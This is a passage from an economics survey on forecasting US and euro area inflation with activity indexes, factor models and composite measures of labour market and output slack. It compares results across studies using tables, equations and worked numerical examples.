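where $f_{it}$ is the forecast from series $i$ and $n$ is the number of forecasts. With $c=0$ this is least squares, which does poorly with so many forecasts. A very large $c$ gives every forecast the weight $1/n$. Stock and Watson reported results for a value roughly halfway between, which had generally been the most accurate of the four they tried. The ridge weights usually improved on the simple average, but the index was still more accurate in every column.

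Financial and monetary series did worse. A single factor from interest rates had ratios between 1.19 and 1.41. Money growth did about as well as the autoregression, probably because its estimated coefficients were close to zero. When Stock and Watson combined the activity index's forecast with forecasts from interest rates or money, the combined forecast was less accurate than the index's own.

They also checked whether the ranking depended on assuming that inflation does not return to a fixed level. Without that assumption, the unemployment forecast's MSE was still 12% to 65% above the index's. For the CPI, the assumption improved the index's forecasts in 1970–83 but worsened them in 1984–96, which matters when comparing the index with forecasts based on past inflation.

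### The index against past inflation

The autoregression's MSE was higher than the activity index's in every case, by 83% and 12% for the CPI and by 29% and 23% for the PCE deflator. The 12% difference, for the CPI in 1984–96, has a standard error of 30 percentage points. In that same case, the autoregression's MSE was 2% lower than the unemployment forecast's.

Stock and Watson's 2002 study of diffusion indexes, their name for estimated factors, gives a second comparison with the autoregression. Its factors also draw on prices and financial variables, which the 1999 activity index does not, and the study reports results for 1970 to 1998 as a whole. The table below compares the factor forecasts with the alternatives for four price indexes, all twelve months ahead and relative to the autoregression.

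| Forecast | CPI | PCE deflator | CPI without food and energy | Producer prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor and past inflation | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Number of factors chosen by a criterion, and past inflation | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Unemployment Phillips curve | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Eight leading indicators | 0.79 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Vector autoregression | 0.91 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 1.29 |
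| One factor without past inflation | 1.60 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 2.76 |

The Phillips curve here is a strong competitor because it also includes the relative price of food and energy and a variable for the wage and price controls of the 1970s. The vector autoregression forecasts inflation, output growth and an interest rate together, each from the past values of all three. Stock and Watson picked the eight leading indicators partly for their success over the same decades, which, they point out, gave the indicators an unfair advantage.

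The one-factor forecast beat all of these rivals in 11 of 12 cases, across the price indexes in the table and horizons of six, twelve and twenty-four months. The exception was producer prices at twenty-four months, where the leading indicators did better.

However, a forecaster in 1970 could not have known that one factor would be best. When a criterion chose the number of factors at each date, the gain over the unemployment Phillips curve was much smaller. For the CPI without food and energy, the factor forecast was worse than the Phillips curve, at 0.85 against 0.79. But Stock and Watson report that a factor taken only from activity series reduced the MSE by about a further 10% from that of the best forecasts in the study.

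The last row of the table shows that a factor cannot replace past inflation. The equations predict how far inflation will move from the latest month's rate, which is very noisy. Without past changes in inflation, the equation cannot average out that noise, and its forecasts are far worse than the autoregression's.

These full-period figures also depend mainly on the early years, when errors were largest. In the 1999 study, about three quarters of the unemployment forecast's total squared error for the CPI came from 1970–83. A method that did well in those years could lose its whole advantage after 1983 and still have a good average for the full period.

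### Atkeson and Ohanian's result

Atkeson and Ohanian looked only at the later years. They tested a textbook Phillips curve, two kinds of model similar to Stock and Watson's, and the Federal Reserve Board staff's forecasts. The benchmark was their simple rule, the four-quarter random walk.

Atkeson and Ohanian ran 264 specifications of models similar to Stock and Watson's, using either unemployment or the CFNAI. Over 1984–1999, the RMSEs were 0.99 to 1.94 times that of the simple rule, a relative MSE of 0.98 to 3.76. Even someone who knew in advance which specification to use would have lowered the RMSE by only 1%. They also found that the forecasts predicted whether inflation would rise or fall no better than a coin flip.

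This is consistent with the finding that the index beats unemployment, but it seems to contradict Stock and Watson's conclusion that Phillips curves beat univariate forecasts, including random walks. The results differ largely because the studies defined a random walk differently.

Stock and Watson's "no change" forecast appears to use the latest month's annualised rate as its prediction for the next year, since their equation measures changes from that rate. Atkeson and Ohanian's rule uses the average of the last twelve months. If monthly inflation is a slow trend plus independent noise, the noise in the twelve-month average has one-twelfth the variance of the noise in the latest month's rate. In 1984–96, the "no change" forecast had an MSE for the CPI nearly two and a half times that of the unemployment forecast, so beating it was weak evidence that the indicators were useful.

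The autoregression is a harder test, but it had a weakness after 1984. Stock and Watson estimated it on data going back to 1960, so its coefficients still reflected the 1970s, when changes in inflation lasted longer. A rule that averages over several quarters was better suited to the later years. In the 1999 working paper, the index's MSE for the CPI in 1984–96 was about 10% below the autoregression's, so the twelve-month rule had to improve on the autoregression by only a little more than 10% to beat the index.

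The starting date matters just as much, because Atkeson and Ohanian's period leaves out the inflation of the 1970s and the fall in inflation after 1980, when activity indicators were most useful.

### Direction and size

Fisher, Liu and Zhou (2002), in *When can we forecast inflation?*, found that inflation forecasts were informative in 1977–84 and 1993–2000 but less so in 1985–92. In a summary of their work, the San Francisco Fed's *Can the Phillips Curve Help Forecast Inflation?* notes that the naive forecast was the less accurate one in 1977–84 but the more accurate one over 1985–2000 as a whole.

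Fisher, Liu and Zhou also disagreed with the coin-flip result. In their tests, the standard models were generally poor at predicting the size of changes in inflation but good at predicting the direction. A model can predict direction well enough to be useful and still have a much larger MSE than the naive rule.

Suppose inflation rises or falls by 0.5 percentage points each year, and a model gets the direction right 70% of the time but always predicts a change of 1.5 points. Its error is 1 point when the direction is right and 2 points when it is wrong, so its MSE is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4, or 1.9. The naive rule misses by 0.5 points every year, so its MSE is 0.25. If the forecaster keeps the model's direction but shrinks the predicted change to 0.2 points, the errors become 0.3 and 0.7 points, and the MSE falls to 0.21, below the naive rule's 0.25.

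Even with a 70% success rate, the shrunken forecast has an MSE only 16% lower than the naive rule's. The forecaster would also have to know how far to shrink the forecast. Still, a central bank deciding whether to raise interest rates may care a good deal about the direction.

### Larger data sets and the choice of model

Gavin and Kliesen (2008), in *Forecasting Inflation and Output*, found that factor models forecast better in a later period. They took principal components from 157 series and forecast inflation from 1997 to 2007, using data from 1983 onwards. For the CPI twelve months ahead, the RMSE was 1.15 percentage points for Atkeson and Ohanian's simple rule, 0.99 for an autoregression and 0.90 for the best factor model. The factor model's MSE was therefore 39% below the simple rule's and 17% below the autoregression's.

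The gains were larger at longer horizons. Two years ahead, the best factor model's MSE for the CPI was 38% below the autoregression's. Three months ahead, factors improved forecasts of the CPI but not of the PCE price index.

But Gavin and Kliesen tried 84 factor models, with one to seven components and one to twelve lags, and picked the best after seeing the results. The improvements are statistically significant at the 1% level, although the test does not account for this selection. The best model for the CPI twelve months ahead used six components, and the 157 series included prices, interest rates and exchange rates. The result is therefore better evidence for using large data sets than for using a single activity index.

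It also shows that Atkeson and Ohanian's rule is not always the most accurate benchmark. Gavin and Kliesen's autoregression, unlike Stock and Watson's, lets inflation return to a fixed average, which suited a period when inflation stayed within a fairly narrow range.

Sandra Eickmeier and Christina Ziegler (2006) combined studies from several countries in a meta-analysis, *How Good Are Dynamic Factor Models at Forecasting Output and Inflation?* They found that factor forecasts were on average only slightly better than those of other models. For the United States, factor forecasts worked better for output than for inflation.

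Anindya Banerjee and Massimiliano Marcellino (2006) reported less encouraging results in *Are There Any Reliable Leading Indicators for US Inflation and GDP Growth?* They compared factor models, automatic selection of indicators, and averages of single-indicator forecasts. Plain autoregressions did well against all three, and the best indicators kept changing.

### How much one test period can show

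Todd Clark and Michael McCracken raised a more basic problem, which is how few independent observations these tests contain. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose two forecasts are equally accurate in the long run, with normally distributed errors that have a correlation of $\rho$. Over $n$ independent forecasts, the logarithm of their relative MSE has a variance of about

$$\frac{4}{n}\,(1-\rho^2)$$

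For the 14 non-overlapping one-year forecasts of 1990–2003 and $\rho=0.9$, the variance is 0.054 and the standard deviation 0.23. If the two methods were equally accurate, the relative MSE would fall between about 0.63 and 1.58 in 95% of such periods. Overlapping forecasts add some information, so the true range is somewhat narrower. Even so, a failure to beat the simple rule over fifteen years does not prove that an indicator is useless. For the same reason, several of Stock and Watson's favourable ratios are weak evidence.

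In their 2008 survey, Stock and Watson tested 192 forecasting procedures in a common framework to reduce dependence on particular studies. They used five US price indexes and quarterly data from 1953 to early 2008. They tracked forecast errors over a moving window of fifteen quarters as well as averaging them over long periods.

They found that Phillips curve forecasts improve accuracy only in some periods. Two versions based on unemployment beat an autoregression almost continuously from 1965 to 1990, except around 1986, when oil prices fell temporarily. These forecasts did best at predicting the fall in inflation in the early 1980s, after unemployment had jumped. A univariate forecast would have been more accurate in the mid-1990s, but Phillips curve forecasts were more accurate in the late 1990s.

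This explains why studies with slightly different dates reach different conclusions. Stock and Watson describe Atkeson and Ohanian's result as sensitive to the sample period and the horizon. But they accept the broader point that, since at least 1985, Phillips curve forecasts have not on average beaten good univariate forecasts, including those from their own UC-SV model.

An indicator that moves a lot only occasionally would be expected to improve forecasts only in episodes. In the earlier example, each point of unemployment above the NAIRU lowers the inflation forecast by half a point. When unemployment is three points above the NAIRU, as in a deep recession, leaving it out raises the forecast by 1.5 points and adds 2.25 to the expected squared error. In an ordinary year, when unemployment is half a point above, leaving it out adds only 0.06. If errors in the estimated coefficients add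 0.10 to the squared error in both cases, including unemployment reduces the squared error by 2.15 in the deep recession and increases it by 0.04 in the ordinary year. Over fifteen mostly ordinary years, a forecaster who included unemployment would see many small losses and perhaps one large gain.

Stock and Watson consider a similar case, in which a forecaster learns that the economy is about to enter a recession and that unemployment will jump by two percentage points. Taken literally, the statistical evidence implies that this news should not change the inflation forecast, but they suspect that a working forecaster would lower it anyway.

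### Forecasts up to 2024

In August 2026, Hamilton and colleagues published a test of the CFNAI that extends to September 2024, alongside an index of their own. To build it, they regress every monthly series $y_{it}$, in logarithms where appropriate, on twelve of its own values from two to three years earlier:

$$y_{it}=k_i+\alpha_{i1}y_{i,t-24}+\alpha_{i2}y_{i,t-25}+\dots+\alpha_{i12}y_{i,t-35}+c_{it}$$

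The error $c_{it}$ is the part of the series that its own history did not predict two years ahead. Most of these errors come from unexpected recessions and recoveries, so $c_{it}$ serves as the cyclical part of the series. The index is the first principal component of these errors across the FRED-MD database. It is closer to a measure of slack than the CFNAI is, because output stays below its two-year-old forecast until the economy has recovered. Its low points therefore tend to come at the end of recessions.

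Extreme months also affect this method less than they affect monthly growth rates, because a two-year error adds up 24 months of surprises. For April 2020, only two series count as outliers, both related to new unemployment, compared with 40 when the same data are expressed as the usual growth rates.

Hamilton and colleagues forecast the CPI with an autoregression, then added six months of readings from one index at a time. One of the competing indexes is the first principal component of FRED-MD, computed by the usual method of Michael McCracken and Serena Ng, who built the database. For forecasts twelve months ahead, the table shows the autoregression's mean squared error (MSE) in squared percentage points and each index's MSE relative to it.

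| Test period | Autoregression, MSE | CFNAI | McCracken–Ng index | Two-year errors, first component | Two-year errors, second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1996 | 5.32 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 1.33 |
| 1997–2014 | 4.21 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.28 | 1.17 |
| 2015–2024 | 3.64 | 1.71 | 1.30 | 1.49 | 0.96 |

In the first period, which nearly matches that of the 1999 study, the CFNAI reduced the MSE by 30%. The improvement came only at longer horizons; it was 19% at six months, and there was none at one month. In both later periods, adding the CFNAI made the twelve-month forecasts worse. In 2015–2024, it raised the RMSE from about 1.9 to 2.5 percentage points.

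The later failures are more striking because the test favored the CFNAI. Hamilton and colleagues used the Chicago Fed's 2024 version of the index for all dates, so it included revised data and weights based on information that earlier forecasters did not have.

The pandemic explains some of the poor result after 2015. The CFNAI fell by an unprecedented amount in 2020, and a linear equation multiplies an extreme reading by the same coefficient as an ordinary one. If a reading of −1 lowers the inflation forecast by 0.3 points, a reading of −15 lowers it by 4.5 points. But inflation rose over the following year. The forecasts of industrial production are consistent with this explanation. Six months ahead, the CFNAI's relative MSE rose from 0.93 in 1997–2014 to 2.29 in 2015–2024, while the first component of the two-year errors had a relative MSE of only 1.03 in the later period.

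But extreme readings cannot be the whole explanation. For inflation, that component still did much worse than the autoregression after 2015, and all three activity indexes had already done worse in 1997–2014, before the pandemic. Another possible cause is that the regressions kept all observations from 1967 onwards. If the link between activity and inflation weakened after the 1980s, the equations would have kept predicting too large a response. A rolling window could help check this, but Hamilton and colleagues used only an expanding one.

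Their comparison does not include unemployment or Atkeson and Ohanian's rule. It shows that the CFNAI stopped improving on forecasts based on past inflation alone, but the CFNAI could still have forecast inflation better than unemployment did in the same equation.

Of the indexes in the table, only the second component of the two-year errors beat the autoregression after 2015, by 4%. It mainly reflects prices and interest rates, so it is hardly a measure of activity. It had also raised the MSE by 33% in the first period and 17% in the second, so a forecaster in 2015 would have had little reason to choose it.

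## Composite measures of slack in the labour market and in output

Most of the series in the Chicago Fed National Activity Index (CFNAI) are growth rates, which may be one reason why the index has not improved inflation forecasts since 1997. Idle workers and factories should hold down prices for as long as there are many of them, even if the number has stopped changing. Suppose output falls 6% below its trend in a recession and then grows at the trend rate for two years. An index of growth rates returns to its average as soon as growth does. After a year, a forecasting equation that uses only the last twelve months of the index no longer includes any data from the recession, even though output is still 6% below trend.

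In principle, a forecaster could recover the output gap by adding up all past differences between growth and trend growth, but any error in trend growth would also accumulate. If trend growth has fallen from 1.5% to 1% a year and the forecaster doesn't notice, the estimated gap will be about 3 percentage points too low after six years. Using several series helps because unemployment and capacity utilisation have different trends from GDP. If both are close to normal, a large output gap is less plausible.

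### How a factor model estimates slack

The first principal component is a weighted sum of the series in a single period. A dynamic factor model adds equations for how the common factor moves over time, which helps to separate a temporary gap from a slow trend. A simple version for slack is

$$y_{it}=w_{it}+b_i\,g_t+e_{it},\qquad \pi_t=z_t+a\,g_t+u_t$$

$$g_t=\phi_1 g_{t-1}+\phi_2 g_{t-2}+\eta_t,\qquad w_{it}=d_i+w_{i,t-1}+\nu_{it}$$

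The first line contains the measurement equations, which link the data to unobserved variables. Each activity series $y_{it}$, such as the logarithm of GDP or the unemployment rate, is the sum of its own trend $w_{it}$, its response to the gap $g_t$, and noise. Inflation $\pi_t$ has a trend $z_t$ and also responds to the gap, so its equation is a Phillips curve. The second line contains the transition equations, which describe how the gap and the trends change from one quarter to the next. Trend inflation also has a transition equation.

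The model can separate the gap from the trend because shocks to the gap fade, whereas shocks to the trend are permanent. *How big is the output gap in the euro area?* (Jarociński and Lenza, 2015) starts from values of 1.352 for $\phi_1$ and −0.508 for $\phi_2$, then updates them with the data. At these starting values, a shock that opens a gap of 1% produces a gap of 1.35% in the next quarter, 0.81% after a year and 0.05% after two years.

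The Kalman filter is the standard method of estimating the gap in such a model. It works through the data one quarter at a time. It first uses the transition equations to predict the gap and the trends, and from these it predicts every series. When the actual figures arrive, it revises the gap by a multiple of each prediction error. With inflation as the only series and its trend known, the revision is

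$$\hat g_{\text{new}}=\hat g_{\text{old}}+K(\pi-\hat\pi),\qquad K=\frac{aP}{a^2P+R}$$

where $P$ is the variance of the error in the predicted gap and $R$ is the variance of the noise in inflation.

Suppose the predicted gap is −2% with $P=1$, trend inflation is 2%, $a$ is 0.25 and $R$ is 0.0625. The filter then predicts inflation of 1.5%. If inflation turns out to be 1.0%, the error is −0.5 points and $K$ is 2, so the estimated gap falls by one point to −3%. When inflation is among the series, unexpectedly low inflation therefore counts as evidence of slack, even if the activity data have not changed. If $a$ were zero, $K$ would also be zero and inflation would have no effect on the estimated gap.

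Suppose the forecaster is also unsure about trend inflation, and the error in its predicted value has a variance of 0.125. The same surprise then lowers the gap only to −2.5% and the estimate of trend inflation from 2% to 1.75%. The filter treats the remaining 0.125 points of the surprise as noise. The split between the gap, trend inflation and noise depends on the assumed variances, which economists disagree about.

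A forecaster can use only the filtered estimate, which relies on data up to the current quarter. Many published charts of the gap instead show a smoothed estimate, in which each quarter's value is revised using later data.

The series in such a model can also come from different countries. Huber, Pfarrhofer and Piribauer (2020), in *A multi-country dynamic factor model with stochastic volatility*, use output and inflation in ten euro area countries from 1997 to 2018. All ten countries share a single output gap, but each has its own trends, and inflation can respond differently to the gap in each country. Huber and colleagues report that the model forecasts inflation more accurately than univariate benchmarks and models with other output gaps.

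### The output gap that best forecasts euro area inflation

Jarociński and Lenza used seven activity series: GDP, private investment, imports, exports, unemployment, consumer confidence and capacity utilisation. They fixed GDP's response to the output gap at 1 and its noise at zero, so the gap equals the percentage difference between GDP and its trend. The other six series can lead or lag the gap. Inflation, measured by a price index that excludes energy and unprocessed food, responds to the previous quarter's gap. Some versions of the model also include professional forecasts of inflation six to ten years ahead. The model treats these as trend inflation plus a constant and noise, so the estimated trend cannot stay far from the forecasts for long.

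The main choice in Jarociński and Lenza's model was how flexible to make the trends in activity. If a trend's growth rate can drift, the trend follows actual output down in a long slump and leaves a small output gap. If its growth rate is fixed on average, more of the slump counts as slack. Estimates from the seven versions they tried agreed on when the gap peaked and bottomed out, but for 2014 they ranged from about −2% to below −6% of GDP.

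Since nobody can observe the true gap, they compared the versions by how well each forecast inflation. They repeated the estimation on 55 sets of data, dated from early 2001 to the third quarter of 2014, each containing the figures available at the time. The table gives each version's MSE relative to that of a forecast that inflation will equal a constant average rate.

| Activity series | Long-run inflation forecasts | Trends in activity | Current quarter | One year ahead |
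|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | No | Fixed average growth | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| GDP | Yes | Fixed average growth | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| All seven | No | Fixed average growth | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| All seven | Yes | Fixed average growth | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| All seven | Yes | As above, but constant means for unemployment, confidence and capacity utilisation | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| All seven | Yes | Drifting growth, smooth trend | 0.73 | 0.81 |
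| All seven | Yes | Drifting growth, with shocks to the level as well | 0.69 | 0.65 |

Using more series helped, but mainly in combination with the long-run inflation forecasts. Going from GDP alone to all seven series lowered the one-year MSE by 10% without those forecasts and by 45% with them. Adding the long-run forecasts to the GDP-only model did not help. One possible explanation is that the long-run forecasts keep the model from attributing every fall in inflation to a change in trend, and the extra series then measure slack well enough to explain the fall.

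The benchmark, a constant average, was reasonable for the euro area, where inflation had stayed close to 2% for years. But it adjusts slowly when inflation falls and stays low, as it did after 2012, whereas Atkeson and Ohanian's rule catches up within a year. The ratio of 0.42 therefore does not show that the model would have beaten the best forecasts based on past inflation.

The ranking also reflects some luck, because Jarociński and Lenza chose the best version using the same forecasts they report. The test covers about 14 non-overlapping years. The best version's MSE was 0.64 times that of the version without the long-run forecasts. By the rough calculation used earlier for US forecasts, two equally accurate methods with closely correlated errors would differ by that much about one time in twenty.

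The figures are sensitive to the design. An earlier draft of the same work, *Output gap and inflation forecasts in a Bayesian dynamic factor model*, excludes all food from the price index and forecasts inflation one quarter further ahead, among other differences. The same version performs best, but its relative MSE is 0.56 instead of 0.42. The GDP-only version has a relative MSE of 1.16 instead of 0.73, which makes it worse than the benchmark. Two years ahead, the relative MSE is 0.73 for the best version and 2.66 for GDP alone.

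*How large is the output gap in the euro area* reports that the best version put the gap at about −6% of GDP on average in 2014 and 2015, while international institutions put it at −2% to −3%. The final article, *An Inflation-Predicting Measure of the Output Gap in the Euro Area* (2018), also concludes that the gap after the 2011 debt crisis was much larger than official estimates.

However, the forecasting test compared only versions of the same model. Jarociński and Lenza compared the size of their gap with the sizes of those published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the European Commission, but they did not use the official gaps to forecast inflation. Their case against the official gaps is indirect. The version of their model with smooth, drifting trends gave a similarly small gap and persistently forecast too much inflation after 2012. The institutions' own inflation forecasts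 were also too high in those years.

The result is still encouraging, because Marcellino and Musso (2010) had found that real-time estimates of the euro area output gap did not help forecast inflation.

### More slack or a lower inflation trend

Barigozzi, Lissona and Luciani (2025), in *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a much larger model. They used 118 series covering 2001 to 2024 to estimate four common factors, which they divided into a common trend and temporary cycles. The output gap is the part of GDP that the cycles explain. They estimate that the euro area had less slack after 2012 than the IMF and the Commission reported, and that growth was slow mainly because potential output was growing slowly.

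They chose the 118 series to limit near-copies. When two price series had a correlation above 0.95, for instance, they kept only one. They also gave the pandemic a separate factor that affects the data only in 2020 and 2021, and excluded its effect from both potential output and the gap. This avoids the problem that affected the CFNAI in 2020.

The two models explain low inflation differently. In the earlier example, unexpectedly low inflation could lower the estimated output gap, estimated trend inflation, or both. Jarociński and Lenza's preferred version ties trend inflation to professional forecasts, which stayed fairly stable, so the model had to attribute low inflation to a lot of slack. Barigozzi and colleagues let trend inflation drift and found that it fell by about one percentage point after the 2008 financial crisis, which explains why core inflation stayed below 2% without a large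 gap. They attribute at least 30% of the rise in core inflation after the pandemic to the output gap. They also report that their gap forecasts inflation better than commonly used measures.

Neither group tested its gap against the other's. The most useful outside evidence comes from *Does the Phillips curve help to forecast euro area inflation?* (Bańbura and Bobeica, 2020), which compared several ways of estimating trend inflation. Professional forecasts worked well for most of the period but badly in the last few years before 2018, when they remained high while actual inflation was low. A slow-moving average of past inflation did better. The most accurate models in these years typically had a low inflation trend, which favours Barigozzi and colleagues' explanation.

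But Bańbura and Bobeica also found some support for the view that simple methods understated slack. In the recovery after the debt crisis, gaps published by the IMF, the Commission, the OECD and the ECB forecast inflation better than gaps from a statistical filter. The filter's estimates showed that the economy had already recovered strongly, while the institutions' estimates showed a weaker recovery. Before that period, the institutions' gaps had no advantage in forecasting. Low inflation in the 2010s may therefore have had both causes, and a model that fixes one of them in advance will overstate the other.

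### Filtered activity and cyclically sensitive prices

In US data, the relation between slack and inflation almost disappeared. In *Slack and Cyclically Sensitive Inflation*, Stock and Watson (2019) compared the yearly change in core PCE inflation with unemployment relative to its estimated natural rate. Each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with a fall in inflation of 0.48 points between 1960 and 1983, but only 0.03 points from 2000 to early 2019.

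They first tested whether a better measure of the gap would restore the relation, and found that it did not. They tried gaps in output, unemployment, short-term unemployment, employment and capacity utilisation, all scaled to be comparable, and none had a slope steeper than −0.07 after 2000.

The gaps did no better in forecasts. Stock and Watson estimated equations on data up to early 2007 and used them to forecast core PCE inflation a year ahead, from 2008 to early 2019. They tested seven single measures of slack, five of them gaps from one-sided trends. The ratio of each equation's mean squared error to that of the same equation without slack ranged from 0.94 for the short-term unemployment gap to 1.74 for the unemployment rate. Only the two measures based on short-term unemployment improved the forecast.

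Stock and Watson then replaced the gaps with filtered series. One of their filters, a bandpass filter, keeps movements that take between 6 and 32 quarters to complete and removes slower trends and short-lived noise. The other is the year-over-year change, the average of the latest four quarters minus the average of the four before:

$$\frac{x_t+x_{t-1}+x_{t-2}+x_{t-3}}{4}-\frac{x_{t-4}+x_{t-5}+x_{t-6}+x_{t-7}}{4}$$

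Neither filter measures how far the economy is from full use of its resources, so Stock and Watson's measures are closer to activity than to slack, despite the title of their paper.

Their composite, the Cyclical Activity Index, is the first principal component of seven bandpass-filtered series:

- output, measured as an average of GDP and gross domestic income
- capacity utilisation
- employment at businesses and other establishments
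- the share of the population in work
- the same share for people aged 25 to 54
- the unemployment rate
- the short-term unemployment rate.

Output, capacity utilisation and short-term unemployment turn about two quarters before the other series, so they enter the composite with a two-quarter lag. The composite explains 92% of the variance of the seven series. Because the series move so closely together, the choice of weights matters little, and there is less noise for averaging to remove than in a set of 85 monthly growth rates.

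The bandpass filter uses data from up to ten years before and after each quarter, so a forecaster could not have computed the same values at the time. Near the end of the sample, Stock and Watson fill in the missing future values with forecasts. An index built from year-over-year changes needs no future data, but its correlation with the bandpass version is only 0.68.

They also changed the measure of inflation. Some prices, such as rents and restaurant meals, depend on local demand, whereas world markets set others, such as petrol. Statistical agencies also have to estimate some prices that nobody actually pays, including those of free banking services. Stock and Watson divided the PCE index into 17 components and chose weights $w_i$, none negative and adding up to 1, to fit

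$$\text{CAI}_t=\beta_0+\beta_1\sum_{i=1}^{17}w_i\,\Delta_4\pi^{4}_{it}+u_t$$

Here $\text{CAI}_t$ is the composite and $\Delta_4\pi^{4}_{it}$ is the one-year change in component $i$'s four-quarter inflation rate. The weighted average is their index of Cyclically Sensitive Inflation. Housing excluding energy gets half the weight and health care gets none, although each makes up 16% of consumer spending.

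The table compares the composite's correlations with yearly changes in three price indexes. The second and third indexes weight their components by share of spending.

| Period | Cyclically Sensitive Inflation | All components | Without food and energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–1983 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 1984–1999 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 2000–early 2019 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The figures for the new index after 1983 are in-sample, because Stock and Watson fitted its weights to those years to make the correlation high. The correlation also holds in the years before 1984, but this is an easy test of the weights because ordinary inflation also moved closely with activity then. Years after 2019 would provide a harder test. The correlations compare activity and inflation in the same quarter, so they don't show how well the composite forecasts inflation, and Stock and Watson did not include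 it in their forecasting test.

Even if the relation proves stable, it would only help forecast an index in which housing has half the weight. Forecasting ordinary PCE inflation would also require forecasts of prices for health care, petrol and the other components that the index leaves out.

### Composites of the labour market

In 2014 the Federal Reserve Board introduced a monthly labour market conditions index, which used a dynamic factor model to combine 19 indicators, including unemployment, hiring, quits and wages. The Board stopped updating it in August 2017 because it no longer considered the index a good summary of changes in the labour market. The estimates had proved more sensitive than expected to the detrending method, and changes in measurement had made some indicators less informative. Including average hourly earnings had also not meaningfully linked the index to wage growth.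 In the Kalman filter, including a wage or price series connects the factor to wages or prices only if the estimated response is large enough.

The Kansas City Fed's index combines 24 labour market series into two numbers, one for the level of activity and one for its momentum. The level roughly measures slack and the momentum roughly measures activity, so a forecaster can use them separately. Both are general summaries of the labour market, and their weights were not chosen to forecast inflation.

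Sebastian Heise, Jeremy Pearce and Jacob Weber, economists at the New York Fed, built a narrower tightness index from two measures, the rate at which workers quit their jobs and the number of vacancies per effective job searcher. The second measure accounts for people who look for new jobs while employed. The economists chose these measures for their success in predicting wage growth. This makes the index promising for forecasting prices, but it may not predict them as well as it predicts wages, because firms can absorb higher wages through lower profits or higher productivity.

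In Italy, the labour market seems to indicate slack better than output does. In *Weakness in Italy's core inflation and the Phillips curve*, Conti and Gigante (2018) built one composite indicator from Italian labour market data and another from financial data. They found a statistically significant relation between core inflation and activity, especially when they measured slack with labour market variables.

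Financial conditions can affect prices separately from slack. During the 2008 crisis, for example, firms short of cash may have kept prices high even though demand had fallen. An equation that leaves out financial conditions could then misestimate the effect of slack. When Conti and Gigante added the financial indicators, the estimated effect of slack generally became smaller, except when the measure of slack was based on broad labour market conditions.

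Conti (2021), in *Resurrecting the Phillips Curve in Low-Inflation Times*, used a factor-augmented Phillips curve, which replaces a single proxy for slack with factors drawn from many series. When slack was measured by the unemployment gap or the output gap, its relation to inflation seemed to have disappeared. When slack was extracted from the labour market composite, the expected relation returned, and the large set of underlying series helped to forecast core inflation. The financial composite helped to explain core inflation in the years of unconventional monetary policy. The Phillips curve became steeper after 2008 and levelled off in 2016.

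Conti's forecasts are conditional: they take the later path of the predictors as given, which removes one of the main difficulties of forecasting. Suppose inflation depends on slack in the same quarter with a coefficient of 0.3, and the typical error in forecasting slack a year ahead is 2 points. An error of that size changes the inflation forecast by 0.6 points, which adds 0.36 to the MSE if errors in slack are unrelated to the other errors. If the conditional forecast has an MSE of 0.25, a forecast that also had to predict slack would have an MSE of 0.61. A univariate forecast with an MSE of 0.40 would then be less accurate than the conditional forecast but more accurate than the one that could have been made at the time.

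The Italian results are therefore good evidence that a broad composite explains core inflation better than unemployment or output gaps do. They are weaker evidence that anyone could have used the composite to predict inflation a year ahead, and they don't show whether it would have beaten a forecast based on past inflation.

### Composites against single measures of slack

A forecaster may do nearly as well by choosing a better single measure. Regis Barnichon and Adam Shapiro compared nine US measures of slack in *What's the Best Measure of Economic Slack?* (FRBSF Economic Letter, 2022). They forecast core PCE inflation over the next year from current slack, inflation over the last year, and households' inflation expectations. They estimated their equation on ten-year rolling windows and made forecasts for 2005 to 2021.

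The number of job vacancies per unemployed person forecast inflation best, with a mean squared error about 15% lower than the unemployment rate's. The rates at which unemployed people find jobs and employed people change jobs also beat the unemployment rate, but by less. The output gap did about as well as the unemployment rate. Labour's share of output and industrial production's share of output did worst. In forecasts of wages, vacancies per unemployed person and the rate at which employed people change jobs beat the unemployment rate by a wide margin.

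The vacancy ratio is a very simple composite. Its logarithm is the log of vacancies minus the log of unemployment, so the weights are fixed at 1 and −1. Unemployment measures only how many people are available for work, and vacancies add information about how many workers firms want. The non-employment index instead adds people outside the labour force to the unemployed. This seems to add little information, since the index has a correlation above 95% with the unemployment rate and its forecasts were about as accurate.

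Forecasts using the vacancy ratio had an RMSE only about 8% lower than those using unemployment, and seventeen years is a short test. If the two forecasts' errors had a correlation of 0.9, this difference would be less than one standard deviation from zero. Barnichon and Shapiro did not include a forecast from past inflation alone, so their comparison shows which proxy to prefer but not whether either improves on such a forecast.

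Bańbura and Bobeica did include such a benchmark. They forecast euro area inflation excluding energy one year ahead, from 1994 to 2018, and their basic equation is

$$\tilde\pi_{t+1}=\alpha\,\tilde\pi_t+\beta\,y_{t+1}+\nu_{t+1}$$

where $\tilde\pi_t$ is inflation minus its trend and $y_t$ is a measure of slack. Because next quarter's slack is on the right-hand side, they first forecast slack from its own past values, so the inflation forecasts are not conditional. They repeated the exercise with different lags, estimation windows and forms of the equation. This gave 36 specifications for each measure, whose forecasts they averaged.

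One study tested six measures of activity or slack in production and eight in the labour market, along with two composites. One composite was the first principal component of all fourteen measures. The other was an output gap estimated partly from credit, money, house prices and interest rates.

The principal component worked reasonably well but was generally less accurate than a simple output gap, which used only GDP and a statistical filter. Stock and Watson found the opposite for the US activity index before 1997. The financial output gap did not improve forecasts after the 2008 recession either.

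The choice of series may explain why the principal component did worse. Six of the fourteen measures are versions of the unemployment rate, and principal component analysis gives more weight to groups of similar series. The standard unemployment gap forecast especially badly near the end of the sample, when it indicated a tight labour market while inflation stayed low. The composite also mixes growth rates with gaps and levels, which can give conflicting signals during a recovery.

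No labour market measure was best throughout. In the last few years, a broad unemployment rate that includes underemployed people and those loosely attached to the labour force did better than the standard unemployment gap.

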